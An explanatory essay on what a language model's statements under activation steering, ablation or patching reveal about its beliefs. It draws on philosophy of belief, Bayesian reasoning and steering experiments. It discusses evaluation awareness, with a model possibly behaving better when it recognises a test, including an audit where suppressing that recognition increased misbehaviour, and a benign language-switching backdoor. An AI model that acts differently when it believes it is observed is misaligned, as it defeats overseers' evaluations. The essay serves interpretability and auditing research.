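# What a Model's Outputs Under Internal Intervention Tell Us About Its Beliefs

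## How researchers change a model's internal state, and three ways to read what it then says

In an internal intervention, a researcher changes the numbers a language model computes while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. The model continues from the altered numbers, often producing text it would not otherwise have produced. Researchers have used the technique to make models more truthful, to switch refusals on and off, and to fill answers with emoji or flattery. AI companies now also use it in safety assessments.

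It is less clear what a statement is evidence of when a model outputs it only after a researcher has altered its internal state. The statement may reflect what the model already believed. It may show only that the model had some representation of the idea. Or its content may come from the alteration itself, in which case it reflects the numbers the researcher chose and tells us little about the model.

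### From text to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each activation in Gaperon-8B can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, which is why researchers talk about "directions" inside a model.

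Layers do not overwrite the activation they receive. Each one contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time, and both add their results to what is already there. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the update, in slightly fuller notation, as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta h_{\text{feed-forward}}^{(\ell)}$$

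where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. This running total is the residual stream. It is the only channel between layers, so a researcher who adds a vector at layer 12 writes to the same place, and by the same operation, as the model's own components. Nothing marks the addition as foreign, although a very large one may stand out by its size.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final activation $x$ by a matrix, the unembedding, and gets one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. When only two answers matter, say "yes" and "no", their relative probability depends on the difference between their logits, the logit margin:

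$$m = x \cdot (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})$$

Here $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the unembedding columns for the two tokens, so the margin measures how far the final activation extends along the direction $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses this fact to track a model's preference between two tokens. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, $P(\text{yes}) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

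### Adding, removing and replacing

The commonest intervention is addition. The researcher picks a layer and replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. To build $v$, one usually collects two groups of texts that differ in the property of interest, runs the model on both, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

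$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{with}}$ is the average activation over the texts that have the property, and $\bar{h}_{\text{without}}$ is the average over those that lack it. For a "this is a test" vector, the first group might be prompts that describe an evaluation and the second matched prompts that describe ordinary use. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two groups share and leaves whatever distinguishes them, including unintended differences such as length, tone, or the letter of the correct option.

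Where researchers read the activations also matters a good deal. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention fixed and varied only the source of the vector, across three models and four families of tasks. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before any answer existed, succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures the state of a model that is about to do something. Such a vector is useful for control, but we should be a little wary of treating it as a record of what the model thinks about its situation.

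The output also depends on the steering strength, $\alpha$. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered outputs from three small models, covering 150 concepts. When $\alpha$ is too small, the concept does not appear, and when it is too large, the text becomes repetitive or stops answering the prompt. Success peaks between these extremes, and the range that works varies by concept. Across all the strengths they tried, overall success ran from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and how they had built the vector. Researchers therefore search for a strength that works, so a striking statement that appears at one setting out of forty is partly a result of that search.

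Removal works by projection. If $v$ has length one, then $h \cdot v$ is the amount of $v$ that the activation contains, and

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

leaves none. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. This is ablation of a direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies it at every token and every layer, which also stops later layers from writing the direction back in. Subtracting only a fraction of $(h \cdot v)\,v$ gives partial removal, or suppression. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ is a different operation, since it takes away the same amount whether or not the activation held any, and can push a model past neutral toward the opposite concept.

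In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run of the same model. Gaperon-8B carries a harmless backdoor from its pretraining: a three-word Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model on a prompt with the phrase and stored the activations. They ran it again with noise in place of the phrase, so that the output went back to English. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one stored activation at a time, and measured how far the French-minus-English logit difference $D$ recovered:

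$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{noise}}}$$

Restoring the output of the last layer's feed-forward network recovered about 62% of the effect. One advantage of a patched activation over a steering vector is that the model computed it on some input. Adding $\alpha v$ can produce an activation that no prompt would produce.

Researchers can also take directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as weighted sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and a person or another model labels it by looking at the texts that activate it most. To amplify feature $f$, with direction $d_f$, researchers can add it like any other steering vector, $h' = h + \alpha d_f$, or clamp the feature by forcing its coefficient to a fixed value. *Pre-Intervention Prediction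 of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) prefers addition because a clamp's effect can change sign between contexts. For example, clamping a feature at 5 strengthens it in a text where its coefficient was 0 but weakens it where the coefficient was 8. With either method, the label is a hypothesis about what the direction represents, and amplifying the direction does not confirm it.

### Reading a state without changing it

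A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier, typically $P = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, trained on labelled examples to predict some property from the activation $h$. Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that turns a margin into a probability. A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues note, when discussing their weaker vectors, that a state can be readable without being a means of changing what the model does.

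A probe can also miss a signal that drives the output. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French text from English at each layer of Gaperon-8B. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classified the text with the Latin phrase as English, with a probability of French near zero. Yet corrupting the activation at the last token in any of those layers stopped the model from switching to French, so the switch depended on a signal there that a probe for ordinary French did not detect.

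Combining the two kinds of evidence is better than having only one. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained a probe on Meta's Llama that predicted which kind of response was coming before the model had written a word, with 87% accuracy. Injecting the probed direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%, ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half, and a random direction of the same length changed nothing. These results are good evidence that the direction matters for the behaviour, but working out what it represents requires further interpretation.

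### One statement, three readings

Suppose a model is given an office task that includes an opportunity to commit fraud. Without intervention, it does the task and never mentions its circumstances. A researcher then subtracts the model's activations on ordinary prompts from its activations on evaluation prompts, and adds the resulting vector to the model's activations during the task. The output now begins with "This is a test."

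On the belief reading, the statement shows what the model takes to be true. Auditors are interested in the version where the model had already recognised the scenario as artificial and the vector only brought that recognition into the text. If so, the recognition should be detectable without steering. For instance, the unsteered model might behave more carefully in this scenario than in one that looks real. In another version, the vector itself creates the belief. The steered model then does treat the scenario as a test, but this isn't evidence that the model the public uses does too.

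Under the capacity reading, which is a weaker claim, the model has a concept of being tested and can apply it to a scenario, perhaps even listing the details that look staged, and the vector activated that ability. Most language models are trained on plenty of text about tests, so the finding would be true but not very surprising. It would leave open whether the model had applied the concept to this prompt before anyone intervened.

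On the forcing reading, the vector simply made certain words, such as "test", more likely to appear in the output, and it would have had much the same effect if the model had been asked for a shopping list. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) draw a related distinction between edits that directly change an answer, edits that later layers respond to, and edits that later layers compute from.

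A small calculation shows how little forcing requires. Suppose the researcher asks "Is this a test?" and the unsteered model has a yes-minus-no margin of −2. Then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} \approx 0.12$$

Now add, at the last layer, a vector that points along $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$ and is long enough to raise the margin by 3. The new margin is +1, and

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

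The model's answer has flipped from a fairly confident no to a fairly confident yes. The parts of the activation perpendicular to that one direction are unchanged, as is everything the model computed in earlier layers. Nothing else has to have changed, including whatever the model had computed about the scenario.

The same vector would flip the answer to any other yes-or-no question that started at −2, such as whether a whale is a fish. It would barely change the probability of a yes on a question where the model was sure of the answer. If "Is Paris in Germany?" starts at −8, the vector moves it to −5, and the probability of a yes goes from 0.0003 to 0.007. A researcher who checks the vector only against well-known facts could therefore mistake a constant push toward "yes" for a specific effect on the belief about testing, because the model would still get those facts right. A fair comparison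 needs control questions with about the same starting margin as the question about testing.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the toy calculation holds exactly, because steering adds the same shift to the logits in every context. In a full network, researchers usually intervene many layers before the output, and the effect of a fixed vector then depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. The toy calculation therefore shows that a flipped answer is compatible with forcing, but not that steering vectors work that way.

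There is also evidence that something close to this happens in practice. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors on multiple-choice questions from NormBank, a dataset that sorts behaviour in particular settings into taboo, normal and expected. While they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If a vector toward "expected" carried the meaning, its effect should have moved to whichever letter now stood for "expected". It mostly stayed with C. Under one reassignment, the vectors raised the margin for the old letters by 3.07 and lowered the margin for the intended meanings by 0.97, after correction for the effect of random vectors. Averaged over four models, the effect followed the letter more than the meaning in all five reassignments.

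Gao and colleagues also isolated the part of each vector that lies along the directions to which the letter logits are most sensitive. That part held 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the effect on the letters. Anyone who tested these vectors only with the original lettering would have reported a successful change in the models' judgement of social norms. The result does not generalise to all steering, because on Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of moral judgements, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter. Researchers therefore need to check each vector on its own task.

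The choice between readings matters in practice because auditors now draw conclusions about deployed models from steered outputs. Anthropic (2026) included evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic took this as some indication that the model may assist with misuse more often in real deployment than its evaluations suggest. That inference assumes the intervention removed the model's recognition of the test. If it instead made the model more likely to comply for some other reason, the extra misbehaviour is a side effect of the steering vector, and users of the unsteered model may never encounter it.

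## What belief requires, and when a steered statement is evidence of it

Whether Claude recognised that it was being tested, and so had a recognition for Anthropic to suppress, is partly a question about belief. Most philosophers treat belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state of taking some proposition to be true, but they disagree about what being in that state consists in. Representationalists look for something inside the believer that stores the proposition. Dispositionalists look at what the believer would do, say and feel in various circumstances. Interpretationists hold that someone believes whatever the best overall interpretation of their behaviour attributes to them. No theory has won general acceptance, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, and ascribing beliefs to AI systems at all remains controversial.

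If beliefs are internal representations, a researcher who edits a model's activations may be editing the belief itself. On the other two views, the researcher has changed a cause of behaviour, and has to look at what the model then does across many situations to tell whether the belief has changed. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describes this contrast in Eric Schwitzgebel's terms. "Deep" accounts identify belief with whatever causes the surface patterns, while "superficial" accounts identify it with the patterns themselves.

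### Four conditions on an internal representation

Representationalism is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind, according to a 2011 estimate by Schwitzgebel quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). It is also a natural view for anyone who can read a model's activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that the usual ways of measuring human belief work badly on models. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can see every number inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a representation of truth, meaning some way the model tags a claim as true or false and uses the tag to work out what to output. They set four conditions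 for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the tags be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well, and a representation that was usually wrong would explain little. The condition resembles Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which says we can begin to interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. But a representation can meet this condition without tracking truth, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable set of test sentences. The condition is even weaker for the statement "This is a test." The statement is true whenever auditors run their experiments, so a vector that would produce the same words during real use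 would still get a perfect score.

Coherence requires that a claim and its paraphrase get the same tag, that a claim and its negation get opposite tags, and that the representation also cover combinations of claims. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that some probes which had seemed to read truth with over 80% accuracy failed this condition. The probes' accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". Uniformity requires that the same representation work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that would be very hard for us to read.

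Researchers can check these three conditions by reading activations without changing them. Interventions help test the fourth condition, use, which requires that the model rely on the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, when it determines its output. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a rainy day, and a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection, it was relying on the representation. The example is persuasive because the researcher edits one claim and the effect appears in a different claim that depends on it. A vector that only made the word "false" more likely would not make the model recommend the newspaper.

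We can look for the same kind of consequence in the office scenario. A model that believes it is being tested should also expect that its emails will reach nobody, that the company in the prompt may not exist, and that no customer will lose money. If amplifying the "test" vector changes those expectations along with the opening sentence, the model is using the concept for more than producing that sentence. The next section describes the sharpest version of this check, in which experiments swap an internal quantity whose correct value is known.

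If a representation passes the test for use, that shows how it functions in general, but an auditor wants to know what it contained on one particular prompt. Similarly, if turning up a dial makes a room hotter, we know that the dial controls the heating, but we still have to check where it was set before we touched it. In Herrmann and Levinstein's framework, then, steering helps to validate an instrument, and the evidence about the model's belief is the instrument's reading on the unsteered run.

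In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets the more demanding target of recovering a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings, ideally as a running record that Chalmers calls thought logging. This would need a psychosemantics, Chalmers's term for a theory of which internal states amount to which attitudes, and with what content. Chalmers expects that at least partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, are possible. Steering vectors fall well short of this target. A vector labelled "being tested" identifies a concept, but it doesn't determine which proposition the concept figures in (that this scenario is a test, say, or that the user is worried about one), or whether the model believes that proposition or is only entertaining it. For example, a model writing a short story about an AI under evaluation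 has to represent "I am being tested" in some detail, but it need not believe it.

### Models without beliefs, and a check on coherence

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) bases an argument on the difference between representing something and believing it. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not, because falsity is a defect in a belief and not in an imagining. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, so its internal states do their job when they help with prediction, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only ordinary pre-training generally have no beliefs, even if they contain a detailed model of the world. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can turn the same states into beliefs by giving them a new standard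 to meet. They acknowledge that human raters reward what the raters take to be true, and they leave open exactly how close the connection to truth has to be. If they are right, a statement steered out of a purely pre-trained model can support the capacity reading at most.

Other sceptics, such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan, object that a language model only predicts sequences of words and so doesn't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. This reply succeeds against the claim that a text predictor could not represent truth. It is weaker against Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that the representations may exist and deny only that truth is the standard for them. But the comparison with evolution also raises a difficulty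 for their view, since natural selection does not reward truth as such and humans plainly have beliefs.

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues define how strongly a model believes a proposition $p$, its credence in $p$, as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of replies that assent to "Is it the case that $p$?", such as "yes" or "indeed", and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of replies that dissent. If we count only "yes" and "no", the model's credence is the probability of "yes" in the previous section's toy calculation, which the vector raised from 0.12 to 0.73. The definition can't distinguish forcing from a change of belief. Hofweber and colleagues restrict it to "revealed belief" and say that it fails for models that lie. Steering can also make a model's answers differ from its beliefs.

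Their account of rationality offers a partial remedy. They regard a direct edit to a model's beliefs as something that happens to the model from outside, but argue that coherence norms still apply to the resulting state. For example, credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose the unsteered margin for "yes" is −2 on "Is this a test?" and +2 on "Is it false that this is a test?" The credences are then 0.12 and 0.88, which add up to 1. Steering that adds 3 to both margins changes the credences to 0.73 and 0.99, which add up to 1.72. A vector that changed what the model takes to be true should have raised the first margin and lowered the second. Asking the question both ways is easy and detects the crudest kind of forcing. It won't detect role-play, because a pretence can also be coherent.

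### Finks, masks and mimics

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) explains belief in terms of dispositions, without appealing to internal representations of truth. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to say so, to look there when you want a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to infer that the fridge isn't empty, and to feel surprise if the beer is gone. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype and holds that a person has the belief if they match it well enough. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Joe may believe there is beer in the fridge but not say so because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. His silence doesn't count against the belief as long as he otherwise acts like someone who has it. The stereotype includes conscious feelings, which models may not have, so a model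 might match only the parts that concern behaviour and inference.

On this view, one steered sentence is a very small sample of the relevant dispositions, taken under strange conditions. Such conditions can make a test of a disposition misleading, which is why most philosophers have given up the simple definition on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the counterexamples. C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device, the electro-fink, which detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. Anyone who tests the wire will find a current, although the wire was dead until the test. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described the opposite problem, in which a fragile glass would survive a blow because packing material masks its fragility without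 removing it.

An object can also mimic a disposition it doesn't have. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) gives the example of an iron cooking pot that isn't fragile but breaks when struck because a grenade is attached to it.

Amplification can resemble either the electro-fink or the grenade. If the vector makes the model treat the scenario as a test and adjust its other expectations accordingly, the intervention has created the belief, just as the electro-fink makes the wire live. If the vector only pushes the word "test" into the output, it is closer to the grenade. The comparison is loose, because a fink responds to someone testing the wire, whereas a researcher adds the vector on purpose. But in both cases the intervention produces the positive result, so an auditor can't infer from it what the model believed beforehand.

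This remains true even if the model did hold the belief. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) describes a glass that is fragile because of one physical property. If struck, it would instantly lose that property and gain another that also makes it fragile. The glass would then break, but not because of the property that made it fragile before. Similarly, a model may have recognised a test all along, while its steered statement comes entirely from the vector. The auditor would then have reached a true conclusion from a statement that did not support it.

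Ablation looks more promising than amplification. If the model recognises the test and some component stops it from saying so, removing that component lets it say so. Because the researcher has added nothing, the content of the statement has to come from what remains of the model. But this advantage depends on the component having suppressed the statement, and removing a component that carries evidence against the statement gives the same result. For example, the ablated direction might represent the details that make the scenario look genuine, such as a plausible invoice. Without them the model may reasonably conclude that the scenario is staged, in which case the ablation has produced the belief by removing the evidence against it. Or the direction might carry a general tendency to answer "no", in which case the ablated model will answer "yes" to this question and many others.

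So the claim that a component was a mask needs evidence beyond the statement that appears when researchers ablate it. The unsteered run can provide some. Joe reveals his belief by walking to the fridge, and a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it might skip precautions that only matter if real people are involved. Researchers can also check whether the component acts late, on what the model says, or earlier, on how it assesses the scenario. And they can ablate it in conversations that give the model no reason to suspect a test. If "This is a test" appears there too, the component was not hiding the model's recognition of a test.

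Another difficulty is that the packing material is outside the glass, whereas the component is part of the model. Handfield and Bird argue that an object with a relatively permanent internal mask lacks the disposition as a whole. For example, a large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the pile combined with boron rods and a mechanism that reliably drops them in when radiation rises is not. Lauren Ashwell disputes this in *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010), arguing that anyone who accepts finks and masks should also accept internal ones. A poisonous berry with an indigestible skin can pass through someone harmlessly, and it still seems right to call it poisonous.

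If Handfield and Bird are right, a deployed model with a permanent, trained-in block on talking about testing is not disposed to talk about it, and ablation shows only what the rest of the model would do without the block. An auditor may have good reason to care about that, because later training or a clever prompt might remove the block. Handfield and Bird also ask why one part of a system should settle what we attribute to the whole, which they call the privileging problem. Anyone who reports that ablation uncovered what the model "really" believes is assuming an answer. On Schwitzgebel's account, the belief could survive a permanent block on speech if enough of the other dispositions were intact, so the unsteered behaviour is again the main evidence of whether the model has it.

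Sometimes the question of what a model believes may have no answer. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, who sincerely denies over lunch that her son smokes marijuana but sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have listed what she is disposed to do, say and feel in each situation, there is no further fact about what she believes. A model that handles an office task as if it were real but calls it a test under slight steering could be in a similar condition. An accurate report would then describe both patterns without concluding whether the model believes the task is a test.

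### Which behaviour to interpret, and whose

Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Davidson would also consider more than the single sentence. For them, what a system believes depends on its behaviour and environment, and its inner workings matter only insofar as they affect these. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief* illustrates the view with a creature made of solid balsa wood. If it always acted exactly like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it would believe that they are hideous. Some versions add background conditions, partly to avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs according to every viable theory of this type and every viable dispositional theory that leaves out conscious experience.

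In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used this idea to measure models' beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including numerical probabilities, bets, and decisions in which one kind of error was worse than the other. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number between 0 and 1, the model's inferred degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models. A belief inferred from one set of outputs predicted outputs of another kind with a concordance of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less consistent,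 and often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet.

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that this is possible for strong models making simple decisions. They also give an interpretationist a way to handle steering, which is to treat the unsteered model and the model with a vector added as, in effect, two systems with two patterns of behaviour. A question about the deployed model then concerns the unsteered pattern. Smolin and Wilder did not steer their models, but their method would suit the comparison. If a vector changes the steered system's belief, its bets, probabilities and decisions should all shift as if one underlying number had moved, whereas a vector that merely forces an answer should change the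 yes-or-no replies and leave the bets roughly where they were.

Attributing a belief also requires saying who holds it. A language model can write as a helpful assistant, a suspicious detective or a villain, and a steering vector may change which character is speaking. If the "test" vector replaces the assistant with a character who suspects everyone, "This is a test" expresses that character's suspicions, and it may be no better evidence of what the assistant believes than an actor's lines are of what the actor believes. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates for the believer: the model with its trained weights, a single instance of it in one conversation, or something in between, such as the model while it plays a persona. They cite Chalmers and, separately, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin for versions of this distinction.

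They also measured how much the choice matters without any steering. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning the model had written. Evidence from one instance usually still helped to predict another, so instances of the same model had much in common, but each one's answers depended partly on its own reasoning. An auditor studying the assistant that the public uses therefore needs evidence that the steered speaker is still that assistant. A change in its tone, its stated identity or its opinions on unrelated subjects would be a warning that it isn't.

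### How far a statement should move us

Whichever account of belief we prefer, the same rule governs the evidence. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that the model held the belief before the intervention, $I$ the intervention and $S$ the statement. Choosing to apply a vector doesn't make $B$ more or less likely, so Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(B \mid S, I)}{P(\text{not } B \mid S, I)} = \frac{P(S \mid B, I)}{P(S \mid \text{not } B, I)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)}$$

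The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A statement supports the belief only to the extent that, under the same intervention, it is more probable in a model that held the belief before the intervention than in one that didn't. How confident or detailed the statement sounds matters only if those features also depend on that earlier belief.

The numbers below are invented to show the effect. Each row starts from even odds.

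| Condition | P(statement given belief) | P(statement given no belief) | Probability of belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| Strong steering | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Ablation, good evidence of a mask | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% |
| Ablation, no such evidence | 0.50 | 0.40 | 56% |

Without an intervention, the ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12 to 1, which makes the probability 12/13, or 92%. Strong steering makes the statement more common whether or not the model already held the belief, so the ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, and the auditor learns almost nothing from the statement. This holds whether the vector forced the words or created a new belief, since either would make the statement more likely in a model that did not hold the belief before.

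Auditors often start with less than even odds that the model holds the belief, because they tend to steer a model after it has failed to mention the test unprompted, and that silence is evidence against the belief. Given the numbers in the first row, silence has a probability of 0.40 if the model holds the belief and 0.95 if it doesn't, which lowers the probability of belief from 50% to 30%. If the two results are independent given what the model believes, a statement under strong steering then raises it to 31%.

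The same statement can be much better evidence for the capacity reading, which is that the model has a concept of testing. Suppose a steered model lists the details that make the scenario look staged. If a model with the concept would do this 95% of the time under the same vector, and a model without it only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 19 to 1 in favour of capacity.

Searching for a steering strength that works also lowers the ratio. Suppose that at any one strength the statement appears 20% of the time if the model held the belief and 5% of the time if it didn't. If a researcher fixes the strength in advance and gets the statement, the ratio is 4 to 1, which raises the probability of belief from 50% to 80%. A researcher who tries 40 strengths and reports that the statement appeared at least once has much weaker evidence. If the attempts were independent, the statement would appear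 at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%, in a model without the belief, and almost certainly in a model with it. The probability of belief would then rise from 50% to only 53%. Neighbouring strengths tend to give similar outputs, so the search would weaken the evidence less than this, but a reader can't estimate how much less unless the researcher reports how many settings failed.

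## Experiments in which the correct internal state is known

In games and small puzzles, the rules determine which state the model should be tracking after each step and what follows from it. A researcher who changes the state inside the model can therefore work out the correct continuation in advance and check whether the model produces it. Researchers who steer a model that takes an office task to be a test have to judge its output by plausibility, because nobody has a complete list of what the model should output in that case.

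The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves, yet probes could read the board state from its activations. When they edited the activations to match a board with one piece flipped, the model's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the new board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that vector addition is enough to make such edits, provided the probes classify each piece as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white.

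It is less clear how far this result generalises. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same architecture on Othello and on three simplified versions of it. Probes recovered the board well in all four cases, but the board was harder to edit in the models trained on simplified games. Steering along the probes' directions worked much less well even in a version where predicting the next move still required tracking the whole board. In that version, players could place a piece next to any piece of their own, and captures became rare. Othello-GPT therefore shows that a model can compute from an internal board, but not that researchers can usually edit the internal states that they can read with probes.

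### Flipping a hidden bit

Shih and colleagues ran a similar test on language models with seven billion parameters. Their puzzle has eight possible states and a short list of moves. Part of the state is visible, meaning that anyone can work it out by tallying the moves and ignoring their order. The rest is a hidden bit that depends on the order.

The experiments used two sets of rules, and the quaternion group is the easier one to follow. Its eight elements are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. We can treat the letter or 1 as the visible part of the state and the sign as the hidden bit. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, or one of their inverses. Starting from 1, move i followed by move j leads to −k, because j·i = −k, while the opposite order leads to k, because i·j = k. The order of these moves therefore changes the sign but not the letter. The other set of rules, the dihedral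 group, has the same visible part but updates the hidden bit differently.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move before giving its final answer. They then supplied a correct trace up to some point and edited the activation at the token that states the current hidden bit. The edit, at layer 12, was

$$\tilde{z} = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

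Here $z$ is the original activation, $s$ is the true state, $\tilde{s}$ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped, and $\mu$ is the average activation for a state. The projection $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a subspace where the two values of the hidden bit separate. This subspace has 16 of the 3,584 dimensions, so the edit has rank 16. The printed text doesn't change, so the trace still shows the old bit while the activation now represents the new one.

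Suppose the start state is 1 and the moves are i, j and i. After two moves the correct state is −k, and the trace says so. The edit changes the internal state to k, as if the first two moves had come in the opposite order. The last move then has different results:

$$i \cdot (-k) = j \qquad\qquad i \cdot k = -j$$

The model should give a plus sign next if it computes from the printed trace and a minus sign if it computes from the edited activation. On new items, the next bit agreed with the edited state 80% of the time under the quaternion rules and 91% of the time under the dihedral rules. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the identified subspace, produced only about 2% agreement, meaning the model nearly always continued from the original state.

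A vector that made a minus sign more likely regardless of the next move would also have passed this item. To rule that out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move from i to j. The correct result is then j·k = i, which has a plus sign, so the same edit has to produce a minus after i and a plus after j. The output matched the move the model was given about 79% of the time under the quaternion rules and 84% under the dihedral rules. A vector that always favored the same sign would have scored 50%.

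Another possible shortcut was for the model to copy its answer instead of computing it, since an activation taken from a different prompt might carry the answer that came next in that prompt. To test this, the researchers transplanted the activation from a single real occurrence of the edited state, choosing occurrences where the next bit had been the opposite of the one now required. The model gave the bit that the current move required on 80% of the quaternion items and 90% of the dihedral ones, and the bit from the source prompt on the rest.

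These results depended on training. The hidden bit was also perfectly readable at the edited token in the original Qwen model and in a version fine-tuned only on final answers, because the token contains the bit. But neither model did better than chance when the researchers edited that token. Of the Qwen models, only the one trained to write the running state used the edited value. A version of Mistral-7B with the same training did so 93% and 94% of the time. When Qwen wrote its own trace, which is closer to ordinary use, agreement on the next bit was 90% under the dihedral rules but only 66% under the quaternion rules, below the 70% threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance. Final answers followed the edited state 85% and 72% of the time, respectively.

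This is very good evidence that an intervention can change the information a model uses in its computation, and it meets the condition of use from the previous section about as directly as an experiment can. To learn what the model was tracking before the edit, we still have to read the unedited activation.

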